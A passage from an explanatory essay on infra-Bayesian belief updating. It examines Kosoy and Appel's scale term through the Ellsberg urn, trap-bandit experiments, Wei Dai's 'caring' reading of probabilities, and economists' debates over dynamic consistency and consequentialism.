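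The same is true of their version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the closed one. The agent took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below, which is optimal. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start and did no updating.

The trap bandit adds learning under ambiguity. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns equal weights to the two arrangements of the arms but doesn't assign weights to "safe" and "risky". The Bayesian agents have a prior over both. Greedy Bayesian agents choose the action with the highest expected reward, while those that use Thompson sampling draw a hypothesis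 at random from their posterior and act as if it were true.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | greedy, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | greedy, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson, prior 99% risky | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson, prior 1% risky | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
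| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | greedy, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than Bayesians who thought the risk was 1%. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian. The advantage in the paper's title is therefore robustness against a badly wrong prior.

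The regret of 39.6 suggests how the agent behaves. In a safe world, each pull of the weaker arm adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the regret, so 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. The agent seems to work out quickly which arm gives a reward more often and then avoid it, because in a risky world that arm would be the trap. The weaker arm behaves the same in both kinds of world, so pulling it gives the agent no evidence that the world is safe. A Bayesian who starts out fairly confident that the world is safe avoids this problem by pulling the better arm.

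None of the tests isolates the scale term. Every option gets the same shift and division, so any other positive divisor would have produced the same actions. The choice of outside payoff could have affected the actions, but the experiments use only the return function. They compare the agent with Bayesians who have a single prior, not with a maxmin agent that applies Bayes' rule to each member of its set, so they cannot separate the effect of the update from that of the maxmin rule. Aryal and colleagues call the program a proof of concept and leave multi-step decisions to future work. It handles finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and its worst-case regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps.

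## What justifies the definition

Dividing by any positive number leaves an agent's ranking of its options unchanged, so the agent's behaviour cannot show that the scale term is the right divisor. Kosoy and Appel give three reasons for using it. They want later choices to match earlier plans, they want values to run from 0 to 1, and they point out that the scale term appears in theorems where the Bayesian version has a probability. Consistency with earlier plans is the strongest reason, but it does not determine the size of the divisor.

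### Agreement with the plan

Suppose a ball is drawn from the three-colour urn, yellow pays 1, and the agent must decide in advance whether to bet on red or black if the ball is not yellow. The plan to bet on red pays on red or yellow and is worth 1/3. The plan to bet on black pays on black or yellow and is worth 2/3, so the agent plans to bet on black.

Someone then reports that the ball is not yellow. If the agent applies Bayes' rule to each member of its credal set, it values red at 1/3 and black at 0, so it bets on red, contrary to its plan for this situation. The infra-Bayesian update with g = 1 gives black a value of 2/3 and red a value of 1/3, so the agent bets on black as planned.

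Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 5 generalises this result. For a given hypothesis, payoff function U, history h and off-history policy σ, the update uses U as the outside payoff. If one continuation after h has a higher updated value than another, then the complete policy that combines it with σ also had a higher value at the start. The same holds for lower and equal values. The agent at the start therefore never disagrees with a choice it makes after the update.

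The identity behind the product rule implies that the complete policies have the same order as their continuations, because both continuations have the same worst-case term E_σ(0★U) and the same positive scale term P^U(h). The order would also be the same if the agent subtracted any other constant, or divided by any other positive number instead of P^U(h), as long as it did the same for all continuations. In counterfactual mugging, the agent refused to pay when each policy had its own subtraction and division.

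Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

- Before the observation, the worst-case expected payoff is the right way to rank complete plans.
- The plans still open after the observation differ only in what they pay inside the event.
- After the observation, the agent should rank its options as it ranked the plans that contain them.

It follows that the agent must rank each option f by E(f★g), where g is what it would really have received outside the event. If yellow pays 1, an agent that used g = 0 instead would bet on red and break its plan. But the premises determine only the order of the options, and any increasing function of E(f★g), even a curved one, gives the same order. For example, replacing each updated value v by 2v − v² would keep the result concave, monotone and normalised, but for an ordinary distribution it would turn a probability of 1/2 into 3/4. To agree with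 Bayes' rule in that case, the update can only shift and stretch the values. That still leaves open which payoffs should score 0 and 1.

### Worst case 0, best case 1

Kosoy and Appel compare normalisation to rescaling a utility function. They also note that the conditions E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1 correspond to a probability of 0 for the empty set and 1 for the whole space.

For events in between, the scale term depends on which payoffs count as worst and best. Suppose yellow pays 1/2 and the report is "not yellow". With payoffs between 0 and 1, the scale term is 2/3. Now let payoffs go up to 2, and leave the payoff on yellow at 1/2. The best case pays 2 on red and on black, so it is worth

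(1/3) · 2 + (2/3) · 1/2 = 1.

The worst case is still worth 0. Since the range of payoffs has doubled, we divide the gap by 2 to compare it with the earlier number, and get 1/2. The urn, the report and the payoff on yellow are unchanged, and the agent need not have any option that pays 2.

| Payoffs allowed | Best case | Worst case | Gap divided by the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
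| 0 to 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 to 10 | 11/3 | 0 | 11/30 |
| −1 to 1 | 2/3 | −1 | 5/6 |

For a credal set, only the relative position of the outside payoff within the range matters. A payoff of 1/2 is halfway up a range from 0 to 1 but a quarter of the way up a range from 0 to 2. For the second range, the interpolation formula with c = 1/4 gives 1/2. Raising the top of the range therefore moves the number towards the lower probability, and lowering the bottom moves it towards the upper probability. If the urn held 30 balls of each colour, every row would give 2/3.

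The range of payoffs does not affect choices, because E(f★g) does not depend on it, but it does affect the updated values. For example, a sure payoff of 1/2 after the report has an updated value of 3/4 if the maximum payoff is 1, and of 1 if the maximum is 2.

Some problems, such as a game with a fixed top prize, have a natural range of payoffs. For agents that act over time, Kosoy and Appel define the payoff as a weighted average of rewards between 0 and 1, so the reward function sets the range. In an open-ended problem, someone has to choose the bounds, and the scale term depends on that choice.

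Appel acknowledged a version of this difficulty when a reader asked why the theory needs measures with negative parts, even if only in intermediate steps. He replied that one could probably do without them by allowing payoffs with no upper limit, but that there would then be no reason to make a payoff of 1 worth 1 rather than a payoff of 10 worth 10. He and Kosoy had a different candidate normalisation for that setting, but he remembered becoming convinced that it did not work for beliefs that depend on the policy. He also remembered being confused about which normalisation was better when Nirvana counts as a reward of 1. They had changed their minds about three times over which redundant a-measures to add to a set, a choice tied to the range of payoffs, and the present convention seemed to work better in their later work on logic. These reasons of convenience are good ones for a theory under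 construction, but they don't make the scale term a measure of how likely an event is.

### The role of a likelihood

When an agent has weights for several hypotheses, the update multiplies each weight by that hypothesis's scale term, just as Bayes' theorem multiplies it by a likelihood. This similarity is not independent evidence that the scale term has the right size, because the mixture depends only on the product of each hypothesis's new weight and its updated belief. If we halve the divisor for one hypothesis, its updated values double, but halving its weight relative to the others keeps the agent's ranking the same.

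Changing the range of payoffs makes exactly this kind of exchange. Give weight 1/2 each to the ambiguous urn and the urn with 30 balls of each colour, and let yellow pay 1/2. With payoffs up to 1, both urns have a scale term of 2/3 for "not yellow", so the weights stay at 1/2. With payoffs up to 2, the terms are 1/2 and 2/3, and the ambiguous urn's weight falls to 3/7. Its updated values rise to compensate:

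| Payoffs up to | Weight of ambiguous urn | Bet on black, ambiguous urn | Bet on black, equal urn | Bet on black, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/7 |

In the mixture, the value of every other option also grows by a factor of 8/7, so the agent makes the same choices. Whether the report counted as evidence against the ambiguous urn depends on a ceiling that does not affect any decision.

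A defender can reply that Bayesians have the same freedom. After an observation L, a Bayesian could leave the weights unchanged and let each hypothesis keep its reduced total probability P(L). The likelihood becomes a factor in the weights only because Bayesians require every posterior to sum to 1. This reply is fair, so the freedom to move factors around is not in itself an objection.

The parallel fails in general because the Bayesian and infra-Bayesian rules fix the unit differently. The total probability that a distribution P gives to L depends only on P and L, so two Bayesians with the same priors and evidence will report the same posterior weights, whatever their payoffs. The infra-Bayesian rule requires a sure payoff of 1 inside the event to be worth 1, and so defines the unit in terms of payoffs. Two agents with the same credal sets, weights and evidence can therefore report 1/2 and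 3/7 while agreeing on every choice. If their outside payoffs differ as well, they may also choose differently. The parallel is complete only when each hypothesis gives the event a single probability, which may differ between hypotheses, because the scale terms then equal those probabilities for every g and every range.

The product rule cannot single out the definition either, since it holds for any ceiling, as do the other laws that make the scale term resemble a probability. Suppose red and yellow both pay 1/2, and the agent learns "not yellow" and then "not red". With a ceiling of 1, the two factors are 2/3 and 1/2, and their product, 1/3, is the scale term of "black". With a ceiling of 2, the factors are 1/2 and 1/3, and the scale term of "black" is 1/6.

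### A measure of caring

When g is not 0, Kosoy and Appel prefer to call the scale term a "caring measure". For a credal set, this reading can be made exact, because the scale term is the highest price the agent would pay for a ticket that pays 1 if L happens, given that it will already receive g outside L and nothing inside it. Without the ticket, the agent's worst-case expected payoff is E(0★g). With the ticket, it is E(1★g) − p, where p is the price the agent pays whatever the outcome. Buying is therefore worthwhile as long as p is at most E(1★g) − E(0★g), which is the scale term.

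In the urn, a ticket on "not yellow" is worth 1/3 to an agent that holds nothing. It is worth 1 to an agent that already holds a ticket on yellow, because the yellow ticket alone is worth 0 and the two together pay 1 for certain. The second agent pays more because the new ticket completes a hedge, not because it thinks "not yellow" is more likely.

The idea that probabilities might express caring is older than infra-Bayesianism. Wei Dai suggested it in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, which lists four ways to read the weights that an agent gives to possible worlds:

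- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one.
- All of them are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
- All of them are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

Dai leans towards the last reading because an agent needs weights before it has observed anything, and any choice of them seems arbitrary. That is a problem if the weights are beliefs, but people may be entitled to arbitrary values. The reading also suits updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that looks best before it observes anything and keeps to it whatever it then observes. Dai regards Bayesian updating as an approximation to that theory that works in most situations.

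Infra-Bayesianism has a formal link to updateless decision theory. Kosoy and Appel consider sets of policy-dependent environments in which the agent's behaviour in the distant future has little effect on the present. Their Theorem 6 shows that the infra-Bayesian agent's best policies are those with the highest worst-case expected payoff over the set. With a single environment, the agent chooses as updateless decision theory recommends. On this view, the update only keeps track of what the agent needs to pursue an unchanging goal, and it is natural to describe the update's divisor in terms of caring.

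Unlike scale terms, Dai's weights are additive, and the weight of one world does not change when payoffs in another world change. Numerically, they are ordinary probabilities with a new interpretation. Their closest equivalent in infra-Bayesianism is the total mass of an a-measure, which Kosoy and Appel also describe as how much the agent cares about an environment. The scale term depends on the whole set of a-measures and on g, so Dai's argument supports it only indirectly.

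Another objection is that a degree of belief should not depend on payoffs at all. One of Dai's readers asked whether the caring view confuses instrumental rationality (getting what one wants) with epistemic rationality (believing what is true). Another asked why someone free to choose the weights should not care only about worlds where everything turns out well. The reply was that people in fact care about other worlds too and want to make them better. The later post *Probabilities are not the right concept* is sympathetic to understanding probabilities through bets, but there too a reader objected that winning hypothetical bets and measuring how likely something is seem to be different concepts.

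Before an update, infra-Bayesians can reasonably answer that the agent's belief is its credal set, which is the same for every g. The scale term combines that belief with the stakes, just as the price someone will pay for insurance depends on both the risk and what else they own. This answer fails after an update, because g is then part of the belief. Suppose two agents start with the same credal set for the urn and hear the same report, "not yellow". The one that would have received nothing on yellow now values a bet on red at 1, and the one that would have received 1 values it at 1/3. Neither updated belief determines how likely red is independently of the stakes.

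One remedy is for the agent to keep its original credal set alongside the infra-Bayesian update. To report its beliefs, it could apply Bayes' rule to each member of the original set, which gives red a probability between 1/3 and 1. It would use the infra-Bayesian update only to make decisions. This remedy treats the scale term as a tool for decisions and gives up the claim that it replaces the probability of the evidence in general.

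### The cost of keeping the plan

Dynamic consistency requires the dependence on g, and economists disagree about whether that is a good enough reason to accept it. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use a decision tree to show why the dependence is required. Once the agent knows the ball is not yellow, the choice between red and black is the same whether yellow would have paid 0 or 1. A consequentialist agent, which considers only what can still happen, must therefore make the same bet in both cases. But Ellsberg's pattern requires a bet on red when yellow pays 0 and on black when it pays 1, so a consequentialist agent must either lack Ellsberg's preferences or break one of its plans.

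In *Neo-additive capacities and updating* (2009), Eichberger, Grant and Lefort see essentially two options, giving up consequentialism or giving up dynamic consistency, and they keep consequentialism.

Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism. They require a plan that was best in advance to remain best after the event among the available plans that pay the same outside it. They therefore apply Bayes' rule to only some members of the credal set, and the agent's plan and its other options help determine which. For the urn, the most cautious of their rules keeps the compositions with at least as many black balls as red when yellow pays 1, and those with no more black balls than red when yellow pays 0.

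| Values after "not yellow" | Yellow pays 0: red | Yellow pays 0: black | Yellow pays 1: red | Yellow pays 1: black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule for each member | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Hanany and Klibanoff, most cautious rule | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| infra-Bayesian update | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Hanany and Klibanoff show that keeping only the composition with 30 red and 30 black balls in both cases is not enough. That composition makes the two bets equally good, but they add a third option that pays the same on both colours, say 0.6. Before the report, this option is worse than red when yellow pays 0 and worse than black when yellow pays 1. To keep those plans after the report, the agent needs a probability of at least 0.6 for red in the first case and at least 0.6 for black in the second, and no single distribution satisfies both.

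If several available plans tied for best in advance and pay the same outside the event, some of their rules also keep those plans tied afterwards. But Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule that ends with a set of ordinary probability distributions can always preserve the ranking of all the available plans that pay the same outside the event. By Theorem 5, the infra-Bayesian update does preserve the whole ranking, which is possible because it ends with a-measures instead. For example, when yellow would have paid 1/2, the agent stops gaining from a higher payoff on black once that payoff passes 1/2. With ordinary distributions on red and black, the worst case can change only where red and black pay the same amount, so the change would come at the wrong payoff. The a-measures can have different masses and guaranteed payoffs, which lets the point of change depend on what yellow would have paid.

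Hanany and Klibanoff prove that every consistent rule of their kind must depend on the set of available options, although it need not depend on options that are clearly worse inside the event. The infra-Bayesian update depends only on the belief, the event and the payoffs outside the event. If one accepts that the past may matter, this is an advantage, because the agent can compute its updated belief before it knows what options it will have.

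Other economists regard either kind of dependence as a defect. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information. The urn illustrates both. An infra-Bayesian agent that bought a ticket on yellow bets on black once it learns that the ball is not yellow, even though the ticket is by then worthless. Without the ticket, it would have bet on red. An agent that applies Bayes' rule to each member of its set ignores the ticket. But if it can foresee its own behaviour, it knows that learning whether the ball is yellow before it bets will replace a plan worth 2/3 with one worth 1/3, so it would pay up to a third of the prize not to be told. The infra-Bayesian agent has no reason to avoid this information,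 because it will carry out its plan anyway.

The disagreement over the sunk cost is about when a hedge ends. Tickets on black and yellow protect each other, since together they pay on 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mix. A critic will say that this protection ends once yellow is ruled out. A defender will answer that an agent that always drops black at that point never had the protection, because it would not have carried out the plan worth 2/3. Hanany and Klibanoff add that dynamically inconsistent agents can end up with a worse outcome than one they could have had, and that consistency makes planning easier to describe. These are reasons to want a consistent policy at the start, but they have less force for someone who already knows the ball isn't yellow and asks only what to do now.

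Al-Najjar and Weinstein also complain that what this literature calls beliefs lack a useful notion of updating. They explain Ellsberg's choices as a habit that serves people well when someone else may manipulate the odds, but that people wrongly carry over into experiments. If they are right, the plan to bet on black was already a mistake, and Theorem 5 only preserves it. Their objection is to the theorem's premise that worst-case expected payoff is the right way to rank plans. Even so, in their *Rejoinder* (2009), they credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and others with exposing a real gap in Bayesian methods, which do not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how an agent should form one.

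Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that existing theories fail to make Ellsberg's choices rational, but concludes that rational choice under ambiguity aims at robustness. In his view, what counts as robust depends on the context, so a rational agent may violate the usual consistency conditions. If so, a mismatch between plans and later choices need not be an error that an update rule must correct.

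Consequentialism also has drawbacks. Pires obtains it with an axiom that makes everything outside the event irrelevant to later preferences, and then requires later preferences to agree with earlier ones only in comparisons with a sure payoff. This requirement is too weak to prevent the reversal in the urn. Yet Eichberger and colleagues show that even this requirement restricts agents that use Choquet values to capacities that are almost additive. Each event that the agent treats as neither impossible nor certain must have the value a + b·π(event), where a and b are constants and π is an ordinary probability distribution. The urn's lower probabilities do not have this form. Given the values for the three colours and for "black or yellow", "red or black" would need the value 1, but its lower probability is 1/3.

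For some credal sets, there is nothing to argue about. Hanany and Klibanoff discuss a condition called rectangularity, due to the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. Roughly, it requires that every probability the set allows for the event can occur together with every conditional distribution it allows inside the event and outside it. The worst case then splits into separate parts. Write v for the value of f when the agent applies Bayes' rule to each member, and w for the corresponding value of g outside the event. Then

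E(f★g) = the lowest value of p·v + (1 − p)·w,

where p runs over the possible probabilities of the event. If p is never 0, this rises whenever v rises, so the infra-Bayesian update and Bayes' rule for each member rank all options alike for every g.

The three-colour urn is not rectangular. To make it rectangular for the report "not yellow", we would have to allow every probability of "not yellow" from 1/3 to 1 together with every conditional probability of red from 1/3 to 1. The lower probability of red would then fall from 1/3 to 1/9. The bet on "black or yellow" would be worth 0 and the bet on "red or yellow" 1/3, so the agent would lose the second of Ellsberg's preferences. It would keep its plans, but only by giving up its knowledge that a third of the balls are red.

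The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because to compute g, an agent needs to know what it would have done in every situation that did not arise. Kosoy and Appel describe this as a theoretical gold standard that real agents do not meet. Suppose an agent learns that the ball is not yellow but has forgotten whether it held a ticket on yellow. It should bet on black if yellow would have paid more than 1/2, and on red if it would have paid less. If the agent has no probabilities for what it held and applies the worst-case rule to that as well, the worst case is that it held nothing, so it bets on red. If it did hold the ticket, this bet departs from the plan that the update was supposed to preserve.

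Kosoy has since doubted that the theory needed a good update rule to reach its main goal, which is to give guarantees in worlds too complex for the agent to model. She wrote that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice. By then she had derived regret bounds for some bandit problems, using an algorithm that picks the option with the best optimistic estimate.
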